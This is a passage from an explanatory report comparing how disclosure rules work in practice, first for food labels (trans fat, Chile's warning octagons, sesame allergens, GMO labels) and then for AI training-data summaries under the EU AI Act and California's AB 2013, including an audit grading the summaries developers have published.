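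All these declines came before the FDA effectively banned partially hydrogenated oils in 2015 by finding that they were not GRAS. But a good deal of trans fat remained in food after the labels changed. Processed foods in 2011 still had about half as much as in 2007. Companies could also list zero for any product with less than 0.5 grams a serving, so someone who ate five servings with 0.4 grams each would consume 2 grams even though every label said zero. Most restaurant food did not carry the panel. In 2013, seven years after the rule took effect, the FDA estimated that removing the remaining oils could prevent up to 7,000 deaths from heart disease a year.

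The ban covered the remaining oils whether or not anyone read a label. The ban's own effect is hard to measure because companies were already changing their recipes and had known since November 2013 that a ban was likely.

### Chile's warning labels

In June 2016 Chile began requiring a black octagon on the front of packaged foods high in sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories. A product carries one octagon for each limit it exceeds. The limits became stricter in 2018 and again in 2019. In 2018, for example, the sugar limit for solid food fell from 22.5 to 15 grams per 100 grams. The law also bans schools from selling these products, restricts advertising them to children and, since 2018, has banned advertisements for them on daytime television. Most studies therefore measure the combined effect of these rules.

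Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024), in *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, followed the grocery purchases of 2,844 urban households from 2013 to 2019. They compared actual purchases with an estimate of what the households would have bought if earlier trends had continued. In every year they counted a product as "high-in" if it exceeded the final, strictest limits. The table shows the results for the law's third year, which began in July 2018.

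| | High-in products | All purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | −36.8% | −20.2% |
| Calories | −23.0% | −8.3% |
| Sodium | −21.9% | −13.8% |
| Saturated fat | −15.7% | −9.6% |

The overall declines are smaller because households bought more of the products below the limits. The net fall in sugar was about five grams per person a day, a little more than a teaspoon, and nearly all of it came from drinks. Poorer and richer households cut their calories by similar amounts.

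The results depend partly on how the trend is estimated. When Taillie and colleagues used 18 months of earlier purchases instead of 36, the fall in calories from drinks remained statistically significant, but the fall in calories from food did not.

Supermarket records show a smaller effect. *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) tracked about 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer, until March 2018. The sugar they bought per dollar spent fell by 9%, and the calories by 6%. Taillie and colleagues estimated a 17.6% fall in sugar for the law's first two years. The Walmart study compared purchases before and after the law, while Taillie and colleagues compared them with an estimated trend, which probably explains part of the gap.

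Shoppers and producers both contributed. Sehgal, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Beverage Reformulation and Sustained Consumer Behavior Change*, used the same household data as Taillie and colleagues to separate the two for drinks. Sugar from drinks fell from 17.1 grams per person a day before the law to 13.2 grams in the first two years. Of that 3.9-gram fall, 1.2 grams came from people buying less and 1.1 grams from new recipes. In the third year it fell by another 2 grams, but new recipes accounted for only about 0.3 grams of this. People switching to other drinks accounted for 1.1 grams and buying less for 0.8. (These effects overlap, so they don't add up exactly.)

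Producers therefore responded mostly at the start, while shoppers went on changing what they bought. Researchers had worried that people would stop noticing the octagons over time. That had not happened by 2019, but the stricter limits and the daytime advertising ban may have helped prevent it. Sehgal and colleagues also didn't allow for earlier trends, so their figures include any decline that would have happened without the law.

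In June 2026, *The impact of Chile's multipronged food labelling and advertising law* (Paraje, Valdés and colleagues, 2026) estimated the law's effect on young children's weight. It compared children who attended pre-kindergarten to first grade during the law's first phase with children who had attended those grades earlier. The probability of being overweight was 2.9% lower for girls and 2.4% lower for boys, according to the Global Food Research Program's summary of the study, *Chile curbing children's weight gain with food labels and marketing limits*. The effect was largest for children who had spent more of their early years under the law. For children this young, the school sales ban and the advertising limits may have mattered as much as the labels.

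### Calorie counts on menus

Calorie counts on restaurant menus have had much smaller effects. *A Meta-Analysis to Determine the Impact of Restaurant Menu Labeling* covers studies of American adults published up to 2014. In laboratories, people ordered or ate 115 fewer calories when the menu included calorie counts. In restaurants and other places away from home, the counts made no significant difference. Restaurant customers may study the menu less closely than laboratory volunteers because they are in a hurry or already know what to order.

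*The impact of interventions to promote healthier ready-to-eat meals* includes ten studies of calorie-labelling laws in New York City, Philadelphia and other parts of the United States. Seven found no link between the law and the calories people bought, while one found a significant fall at Starbucks. The reviewers rated both the Starbucks study and one of the seven that found no link as strong. These studies measured customers' purchases, so they do not show whether restaurant chains changed their recipes or portions.

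### Retailers, regulators and courts

There is little evidence that shops drop products because of their labels. Sehgal and colleagues found that about 44% of the high-sugar drinks Chilean households bought before the labelling law disappeared from their purchases in its first phase. But so did 46% of the low-sugar drinks, which suggests normal turnover. Barahona and colleagues also found few signs that the law caused products to enter or leave Chilean shelves. In the United States, Natural Grocers does keep genetically engineered food off its shelves where it can, but it has had to identify that food itself.

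Lawmakers have used labels more directly. In Chile, foods that exceed set limits must carry an octagonal warning label and can't be sold in schools, so their producers lose school sales whether or not students read the label. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified (GMO) food took effect on 1 July 2016 and helped push Congress to pass the national law that replaced it, which President Obama signed on 29 July.

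Lawsuits are harder to credit to disclosure, because cases such as POM Wonderful's against Coca-Cola were about whether a label misled people, not about what an accurate label had revealed.

### Bakers who added sesame

Since January 2023, US companies have had to declare sesame as a major allergen. Some responded by setting aside equipment or whole factories as sesame-free. Others began adding sesame to bread and buns that had never contained it, and listed it on the label.

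The bakers added sesame because traces of it could lead to a recall. LAist's *A sesame allergy law has made it harder to avoid the seed* quotes a letter to Congress from Eric Dell, head of the American Bakers Association, saying that sesame seeds are small and light and get into hard-to-reach parts of shared equipment. Dell added that the FDA usually expects a recall when a product contains traces of an allergen, even if the package has a "may contain" warning. A bakery could clean its equipment thoroughly and still risk a recall, or add a little sesame, declare it and avoid that risk.

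Families with sesame allergies lost foods they had relied on when some companies began intentionally adding sesame. In *An Update on Sesame Allergen Labeling on Food Packages* (2023), Califf, then FDA commissioner, called this "a practice with an outcome we do not support". Allergic Living's *FDA Criticized for Response to Bakers Adding Sesame Allergen* (2023) reports that critics found the agency's response "tepid". CSPI petitioned the FDA to crack down on the practice, and its *FDA urged to prohibit food companies from intentionally adding an allergen, sesame* quotes a mother whose daughter could no longer eat foods that had been safe.

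The FDA responded by adding a chapter on allergens to its guidance on preventing contamination, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA updates guidance to address food manufacturers circumventing allergen cross-contact requirements*. The magazine says the agency can stop a company from listing an allergen that isn't in the food, but not from adding the allergen to the recipe. The evidence is mostly company statements and customer complaints, so it doesn't show how many products changed.

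### Vermont's GMO label

Opponents of GMO labelling feared that shoppers would take the label as a warning and become more hostile to the technology. The economist Jayson Lusk had expected this too, he writes in *GMO labels*, a blog post about a study that found the opposite.

*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) combined 7,871 survey responses from before and after Vermont's labels appeared. The labels carried a statement such as "produced using genetic engineering", and many stayed on packages for months after federal law overrode Vermont's labelling law. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant most opposed to genetically engineered food, the average in Vermont fell from 3.85 to 3.62. In the rest of the country, where there were no such labels, it rose slightly, from 3.23 to 3.27. Opposition in Vermont fell by 0.28 points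 relative to the rest of the country.

The paper's main figure, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from a calculation that lets Vermont and the rest of the country follow different trends. This gives a fall of 0.59 points, about twice as large as in the simple comparison, which implies a fall of about 7%.

The individual surveys are a reason for even more caution. Vermont's average was 3.74 in March 2014 and 4.01 in March 2016, just before the labels appeared. It dropped to 3.47 in November 2016 but was back at 3.72, almost its 2014 level, by March 2017. The measured fall is therefore partly due to an unusually high reading just before the labels.

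Kolodinsky and Lusk relied on two different questions. Vermonters told telephone pollsters whether they supported or opposed GMOs in food, while people elsewhere said in an online survey how worried they were about genetically modified food as a health hazard. Kolodinsky and Lusk compared changes over time to cancel out a constant gap between the two questions, but answers to them may not move together. Still, none of their five versions of the calculation showed the rise in opposition that critics of labelling had predicted. They didn't measure whether Vermonters bought more or less GMO food.

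### When labels worked

These cases suggest that a label is most likely to change behaviour when it concerns a known hazard and gives people one thing to compare, and when producers have a cheap substitute and someone checks the label. The trans fat label met all four conditions, so we can't tell from it which mattered most. Research on producers is also concentrated in a few countries. Of the 39 articles in *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, 21 were about Australia and New Zealand.

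Warning labels change what people buy mainly when people believe a substance is harmful but don't already know which products contain it. In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (2023), Barahona, Otero and Otero surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no warning labels in 2019, about the sugar in soft drinks and the calories in breakfast cereals. The correlation between people's guesses and the real figures was 0.94 for soft drinks, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.23 for cereals. After Chile introduced its octagonal warning labels, sales of labelled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabelled ones, compared with about 10% for soft drinks. These figures overstate the loss of sales because they count a switch from a labelled product to an unlabelled one twice. The paper found that shoppers mostly moved away from products they had wrongly thought were healthy.

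The trans fat label and Chile's octagon each gave shoppers one thing to compare, either the grams of trans fat or whether the octagon was on the package. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* pooled studies of labels and found that traffic-light labels multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 1.5, while nutrient warnings multiplied them by 3.61. If half of all shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, about 60 in 100 would do so with traffic lights and 78 in 100 with warnings. Many of the pooled studies were experiments, and the changes in Chilean shops were smaller.

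A simple label can also be too blunt to help shoppers choose between similar foods. In the Walmart data, categories that made up 59% of spending had octagons on nearly all of their products or on almost none. A limit also gives producers little reason to make further cuts once their products are below it. *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages* (Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues, 2025) studied Chilean products after the final limits took effect and found further cuts in sugar, but mainly in products already near the limits, according to Sehgal and colleagues.

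Manufacturers changed the recipes of nearly all the Chilean yogurts above the sugar limit, but they did so for only 5% of the cookies with labels. Yogurt makers can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener, but sugar gives a cookie much of its bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble. Sweeteners can bring problems of their own, and Chile doesn't require a warning for them, although several countries that later copied its labels do. It was also cheaper for the bakers to add sesame than to keep it out.

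Chilean producers largely complied with the labelling rule, according to the Global Food Research Program's *Chileans bought less sugar, salt, saturated fat and calories*. It is fairly easy to check whether a product needs the octagonal warning label, because anyone can compare the limits with the numbers on the package. The threat of a recall was also a strong check under the sesame rule, but it applied to undeclared traces and not to the decision to add sesame.

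Brazil tightened its rules on "trans-fat-free" claims between 2010 and 2013. *Trans-Fat Labeling in Packaged Foods Sold in Brazil* compares all the packaged foods in two supermarkets before and after the change. The use of ingredients that contained or might contain industrial trans fat fell by 14%, and among baked goods and cereals it fell from 59% of products to 35%. But companies also used fewer specific names for these ingredients and more general names like "vegetable fat", which don't tell a shopper whether the food contains trans fat.

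## What AI rules require about training and fine-tuning data

A reader learns less from a training-data summary when the law lets the developer describe some sources in general terms instead of naming them, much as a food company can write "vegetable fat". The EU and California treat fine-tuning differently, so a company that adapts someone else's model may have to publish a summary in California but not in the EU.

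### Which models the EU rule covers

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train them. A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Models trained with that much computation typically have about one billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which is small by current standards. Exceptions are possible for larger models that do only a narrow job and for smaller ones that are versatile.

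The Act exempts many open-source models, which anyone can download and change, from other paperwork but still requires the summary. The rule also covers a model that a company uses only internally, if the company needs it to provide a service to others or if the model affects people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope.

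### What a developer fills in

In July 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses, the European Commission published the template that developers must use. It requires more detail about public sources than about private ones, to protect trade secrets.

The developer starts by ticking the types of data it used (text, images, audio, video or other) and one of three size ranges for each. For text, the ranges are under one billion tokens, one billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, where a token is a word or part of a word. The middle range is so wide that a model trained on 2 billion tokens gets the same tick as one trained on 9 trillion, which is 4,500 times as much text. The developer also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the month it last collected data.

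The developer doesn't have to break these totals down by source, so a reader can't tell whether licensed newspapers made up half of the text or a thousandth of it.

Developers must name and link to the large public datasets they used. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. A developer that used 15 trillion tokens of public text, for example, could leave a dataset of up to 450 billion tokens unnamed, roughly the text of three million books. Developers must still describe their smaller datasets in general terms, and they can't split a large dataset to get under the limit.

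A developer that crawled the web itself must name its crawlers (the programs that fetch pages) and say when they ran and whether they respected paywalls and website owners' instructions. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If two million domains were crawled, a large developer would list 200,000 and a small or medium-sized one would list 1,000.

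The owner of a recipe blog that isn't on the list can ask the developer whether it used the blog. The Commission recommends that developers answer such requests, but they don't have to.

The domain list also leaves out pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, because the archive counts as a public dataset under the template. A developer that used Common Crawl can name it, link to it and describe in general terms how it selected pages. The blog's owner can search the archive for the blog but can't find out whether the developer kept its pages.

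Developers say much less about private data. If they signed licences with copyright owners, they tick "yes" and give the type of data, without naming anyone. The Commission reasons that the owners already know about the deals they signed, but researchers, competitors and the owners of unlicensed works don't. Developers name other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, only if the datasets are publicly known.

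Developers must say whether they trained on users' conversations with their AI models, and whether they used data from their other services, such as email or social media. They describe the services but not how much data came from each. This section excludes customer data that a developer uses to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. If the insurance company with two thousand letters sent them to an AI developer for fine-tuning, the developer wouldn't report them as user data.

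Synthetic data, meaning data that an AI model generated, has its own section. The developer names the model that generated the data if that model is on the market. If it isn't, perhaps because the developer built it for internal use, the developer describes the model and sometimes its training data. Otherwise, a developer could hide a source by training one model on it and a second model on the first one's output.

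The form ends with two questions about how the developer handled the data. EU copyright law lets companies copy works to analyse them unless the owner has opted out, so the developer must explain how it respected opt-outs. It must also describe, in general terms, any measures it took to remove illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist propaganda, but it doesn't have to say how well those measures worked.

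### Deadlines and enforcement in the EU

The duty to publish a summary of training data took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, and if they can't reconstruct part of the information without disproportionate burden, they can leave a gap and explain why. The summary must be on the developer's website by the day the model goes on sale in the EU. If the developer trains the model further on data that would change the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

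The Commission's AI Office couldn't fine anyone for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand corrections and impose fines. A company with worldwide turnover above €500 million can be fined up to 3% of that turnover, so one with €20 billion could pay €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

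The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, writes there that the office had been "very cooperative" until then and now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A request for information isn't a finding that a company broke the rules.

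### California's 12 topics

AB 2013 covers any generative AI system or service, free or paid, that a developer has released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians. It has no minimum size, so it covers a small program that draws kitchen designs as well as a general chatbot. Developers' documents were due by 1 January 2026, even for older systems.

California has no official disclosure form. *Civil Code section 3111*, which now contains AB 2013's main requirements, lists 12 topics a developer must cover. The table pairs each topic with the nearest field in the EU template.

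| California topic | Nearest EU field |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and of the top crawled domains |
| How the datasets further the system's purpose | None |
| Number of data points, in general ranges | One of three size ranges for each type of data |
| Types of data points | Types of content, such as fiction or source code |
| Whether any data have copyright, trademark or patent protection | No direct question, but the developer explains how it respected copyright opt-outs |
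| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Whether it signed licences with copyright owners or got private data elsewhere |
| Whether the datasets include personal information | No direct question, but the developer says whether it used its own users' data |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information (anonymous data about groups of people) | None |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Measures to remove illegal content |
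| Collection period, and whether collection continues | Collection period for crawled data, and the latest date overall |
| When the developer first used the datasets | None |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | The same, plus the models that produced it |

California's list is broader, but five of its topics are questions that a developer could answer with "yes" or "no". Copyright protects almost every web page, so an author learns nothing about a particular book from a "yes" to the copyright question.

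The law also leaves important terms open. It doesn't specify how precisely a developer must identify a "source", so a developer might argue that "publicly available websites" is enough for a high-level summary. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reads "data" as covering almost any item that a developer uses for training. If a "data point" can be a word, a page or a whole book, one developer may report a trillion data points and another a billion for the same library. The EU's size ranges are crude, but they use one unit for all text.

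The EU template is more useful for finding out whether a developer crawled a particular large website, while AB 2013 is more useful for learning why a developer chose its data or whether the data include personal information.

### California's exemptions and penalties

AB 2013's three exemptions cover systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft in US airspace, and national security, military or defence systems that only federal bodies can use. The words "sole purpose" keep the security exemption narrow, since a general chatbot that can also spot fraud has other purposes.

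Because the law sets no penalty, the most likely way to enforce it is through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts punish business practices that break other laws. The state's attorney general and some local prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if they have lost money or property, and an author would struggle to show that a missing summary caused such a loss. Those who can sue may seek a court order to comply or their money back, but not damages.

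The size of a penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. A maximum of $2,500 for each missing document would mean little to any AI company, but if the court counted one violation for each Californian who used the system, 100,000 users would bring the maximum to $250 million.

### One fine-tuned model under both laws

Suppose a law-software firm takes another company's general model, which took 10²⁵ operations to train, and uses 10²³ operations to fine-tune it on court rulings and contracts. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter, so if the model has 100 billion parameters, the firm could train it on about 170 billion tokens, or more than a million books.

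Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than one-third of the original model's training operations. The original model here took 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The firm has used 10²³, or 1% of the original, so it owes no summary. If it had crossed the threshold, its summary would have named the original model and covered only the data the firm added.

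The Commission's FAQ still gives the threshold and describes it as deliberately high so that most companies can adapt models without extra paperwork. Because the threshold is in the guidelines and not in the Act, the Commission can change it without new legislation. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

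The result depends on who does the training. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, the threshold applies only to companies that modify another developer's model. If the original developer had fine-tuned its own model on the same rulings and contracts, it would have had to include the data in its summary, however little computing it used. A company that trained a new model from scratch with slightly more than 10²³ operations would probably have to publish a summary too.

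The firm may not know how much computing the original model took, because developers often keep that figure secret. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the firm can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed number that depends on whether the original model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and puts extra safety duties on its developer.

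| What the firm knows about the original model | Threshold | Does 10²³ cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| It took 10²⁵ operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Operations unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Operations unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | Yes |

The original model in this example is exactly at 10²⁵ and so isn't presumed to have systemic risk. If its developer kept the figure secret and the firm couldn't estimate it, the firm would cross the threshold and have to provide a summary for the same work. The firm would probably avoid this by estimating the figure, which the guidelines allow.

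California sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies an AI system for use by members of the public. A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the definition, which includes the results of fine-tuning. If a company sells its fine-tuned software to the public and the software handles legal questions much better than the original model, the company probably has to publish a document about the training data. If fine-tuning only made the answers more formal, the company could argue that nothing material had changed.

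The difference is even larger for small projects. The insurance company's two thousand letters contain about a million tokens, and fine-tuning on them would take less than a hundred-thousandth of the law-software firm's computing. The insurer wouldn't have to publish an EU summary unless the original model were tiny. In California, it might have to provide a document if its customers could use the fine-tuned model and the model's performance had materially changed. If only its own staff used the model to draft letters, the California law probably wouldn't apply, because the system wouldn't be available to the public.

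The California statute is also unclear about how much a fine-tuning company must describe. In one place it refers to data "used by the developer", which suggests only the data the company added. In another it refers to datasets "used in the development" of the system, which could include everything used to train the original model. The law-software firm couldn't describe the original model's data in any detail unless that model's developer had published it.

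There is a good case for the EU's high threshold, since thousands of companies fine-tune models and few people would read a summary for each. But a small amount of fine-tuning data can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and the amount of computing used is a poor measure of that change. California's test is closer to what users would notice, but each company has to apply it without a numerical threshold.

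### Where developers judge their own status

Both laws leave the decision about whether a duty applies largely to the company that would have to carry it out.

| Decision | Test | Must the company report a decision that the duty doesn't apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model general-purpose? (EU) | About 10²³ operations, with exceptions | No |
| Did a modification make the company a provider? (EU) | More than one-third of the original computing | No |
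| Does new training data require an early update to the summary? (EU) | A "materially significant" change | No |
| Is a modification substantial? (California) | A material change in functionality or performance | No |
| Does an exemption apply? (California) | For example, a sole purpose of security and integrity | No |
| Is a system in a sensitive area not high-risk? (EU) | The conditions in Article 6(3) | Yes, in an EU database |

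The AI Office can ask a company to justify its answer, but only if it has a reason to. An original developer gains little in its summary obligations by calling an update a new model, because the new model's summary has to cover only the added data and link to the old one. It gains more by deciding that the added data are too minor to justify updating the summary early, since it can then wait up to six months.

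The AI Act puts strict requirements on AI systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, policing and border control. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a provider can nevertheless decide that its system isn't high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a person who makes the decision. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically assess someone's personal characteristics. The exemption, in Article 6(3), is the closest AI counterpart to a self-affirmed GRAS conclusion because it concerns a system's risk and not its training data.

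The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 is meant to narrow this judgement, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A tool that points a recruiter to relevant data may be doing preparatory work, but one that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a "decisive role" and doesn't qualify for the exemption. By that standard, software that finds a certificate in an application might be exempt, while software that ranks the applicants would not be.

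A provider that uses the exemption must write down its assessment before selling the system, show it to national authorities on request and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to simplify EU digital law. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by campaign groups, objected that authorities wouldn't have known which providers had exempted themselves, and so whose assessments to request.

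The European Parliament and the member states kept the registration but shortened it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, deleted from each entry the list of countries where the system is on sale and the "short summary of the grounds" for the exemption, as the original wording in Statewatch's *Annex II* puts it.

EDRi's complaint that providers no longer have to publish their reasons is largely right, although according to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* they must still state which condition of Article 6(3) they rely on. For the certificate-finding software, the provider would have to state that the software does a preparatory task, but not why the provider believes recruiters don't simply follow its results. The new law's stated reason for the cut is to reduce costs, but the saving must be small because the provider still has to write the full assessment.

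Providers have some time before they need to make this judgement, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules on classifying and running high-risk systems in these areas to 2 December 2027.

### Proposals in the US Congress

The TRAIN Act, a bipartisan federal bill that Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners seek training records instead of requiring a public summary, as the EU template and AB 2013 do. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could obtain a subpoena for the relevant records through a federal court. If the developer ignored the subpoena, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

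A novelist could therefore find out whether a particular book was in the training data, which neither existing law guarantees. Only the novelist would get this information, and they would need some grounds for suspicion before asking.

An earlier bill, which Adam Schiff introduced in the House in 2024, would have made developers send the US Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data at least 30 days before releasing a model. It lapsed when that Congress ended. The TRAIN Act will lapse in the same way if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027.

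Other federal proposals would override state laws such as AB 2013. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so developers have to comply with AB 2013 unless Congress or a court blocks it. The AI company xAI has sued to block it.

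## What AI developers have published so far

For most of the first year that the EU required training-data summaries, the largest AI developers instead published a few sentences about their data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, reprints the passages for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3. OpenAI described all of GPT-5's data in one sentence, listing the sources as the internet, partners, and OpenAI's own users, trainers and researchers.

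In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for proper summaries of AI training content for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works for Mozilla, which paid for the audit. They found four summaries, plus a Microsoft document that roughly followed the EU template without being labelled as a summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The leading developers still had none in March, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* (2026) in Tech Policy Press.

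The number of public summaries rose sharply around 2 August, when the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count for 7 August. By 2 December the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 summaries, of which the lab had graded 64. The list also included 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the lab could find none.

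Both December figures are rough. Twelve of the 16 summaries awaiting a grade are for Microsoft models, including some from 2023 that don't need a summary until August 2027. The count of 46 missing summaries depends on the lab's own reading of the law, and it may be too high. OpenAI, for example, published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and one summary may be enough if Luna is the base model and Sol differs little from it. The count may also be too low, since Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei are all absent from the December lists, though the lab noted in August that they had recently released models.

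### How the audit grades a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues give each summary two grades. Transparency measures whether the developer supplied the information clearly, completely and consistently. Usefulness measures whether readers can find the document, understand it and act on it, for example by asking a developer to stop using their work.

The auditors split the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives a contact address. A summary scores 1 for passing a check, 0.5 for partly passing and 0 for failing. Each check has a weight from 1 to 25, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, and a section's percentage is the weighted average of its check scores. The lab converts percentages to letter grades, with A+ starting at 95%, A at 90%, B+ at 80%, B at 75%, C+ at 60%, C at 50%, D+ at 40% and D at 25%. Anything lower is an F.

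Apertus, a family of open models from a Swiss public initiative, had the best of the five early documents, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Bria AI, which makes image models, got a B+ and an A. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, got a B+ for both. SpeakLeash, a Polish project that had fine-tuned a Mistral model, got a B+ and a C+, partly because it referred readers to outside papers for its list of public datasets. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got a D and an F. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

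The grades measure how well a developer filled in a form. The auditors assumed that the answers were true unless the document contradicted itself, so a developer could get an A+ with an invented but consistent list of datasets. The auditors also counted the template's optional fields as compulsory, to reward developers who filled them in. A developer can therefore lose points without breaking any rule, and the grades are not legal findings. One auditor scored each of the early documents and another checked the result, which is weaker than two people scoring separately. The auditors chose the weights themselves and had not yet tested their framework with authors, regulators or developers.

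### Which developers got which grades

The table counts the 64 graded summaries on the December list.

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Small, mostly European developers got all of the A grades. The French company Pleias got two A+ grades for one of its summaries, and the Apertus team, OpenLLM France, Bria AI and the German company Aleph Alpha each got at least one A or A+. Among very large companies, NVIDIA did best, with a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. Google's two graded summaries got a C+ and a C. Each of OpenAI's six got a C+ and a D+, and all eight of Anthropic's got a D+ for usefulness. DeepSeek got a D+ for both transparency and usefulness, and the image company Midjourney got a D and a D+.

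The list's totals are counts of documents, so developers with many models have a large effect on them. Only 15 of the 64 summaries got a B or better for transparency, but those 15 came from 11 of the 28 developers.

The table compares the AI Accountability Lab's section scores for the first Apertus summary (*Apertus*, 2026) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summary (*GPT-5.5*, 2026). It shows where a large developer loses points. A dash means no usefulness check applied.

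| Section (transparency / usefulness, %) | Apertus | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 87 / 84 | 87 / 66 |
| General information | 75 / 94 | 67 / 91 |
| Public datasets | 100 / 100 | 50 / 8 |
| Private datasets | 100 / – | 35 / 100 |
| Crawled data | 100 / – | 73 / 24 |
| User data | 100 / – | 74 / 50 |
| Synthetic and other data | 100 / – | 93 / 71 |
| Data processing | 100 / 100 | 90 / 57 |
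| Overall | 93 / 97 | 68 / 48 |

OpenAI did about as well as the Apertus team on general information but much worse on public datasets and crawled data, the two sections that matter most to someone who wants to know whether a developer used a particular website. It named only one public dataset and didn't list the sites it had crawled.

Some of the difference reflects the models rather than the developers' candour. Four of Apertus's perfect scores came from sections that mostly didn't apply to it. A developer that uses no private datasets can say so in one word and get full marks, while a company that buys data from dozens of suppliers has many more chances to lose points. Bria AI had the same advantage because it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires little detail about that. But Apertus also got full marks for public datasets, where its team had a lot to describe.

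### The recurring gaps

In its August post, the lab reported the same faults in many summaries. The first was that the documents were hard to find. Google, Anthropic and Mistral had put theirs on pages that the auditors came across almost by accident, and OpenAI linked to its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act instead of from its model documentation. The titles can also be confusing. The summary for xAI's Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, is in SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which lists the newer model only under "model name".

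Some developers used one document for several models. Google's covered a whole "family" of models that it had trained in significantly different ways. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models, and the auditors found that these often differed in important ways. A single document can leave out such differences, so an author can't tell which model was trained on a particular source.

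Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public web archive that regularly publishes new collections of pages, but didn't say which collections they used. Suppose the owner of the recipe blog deleted an old post in 2022. If a developer used only collections from 2024, the post probably isn't in the training data, but if it used all of them, the post may well be.

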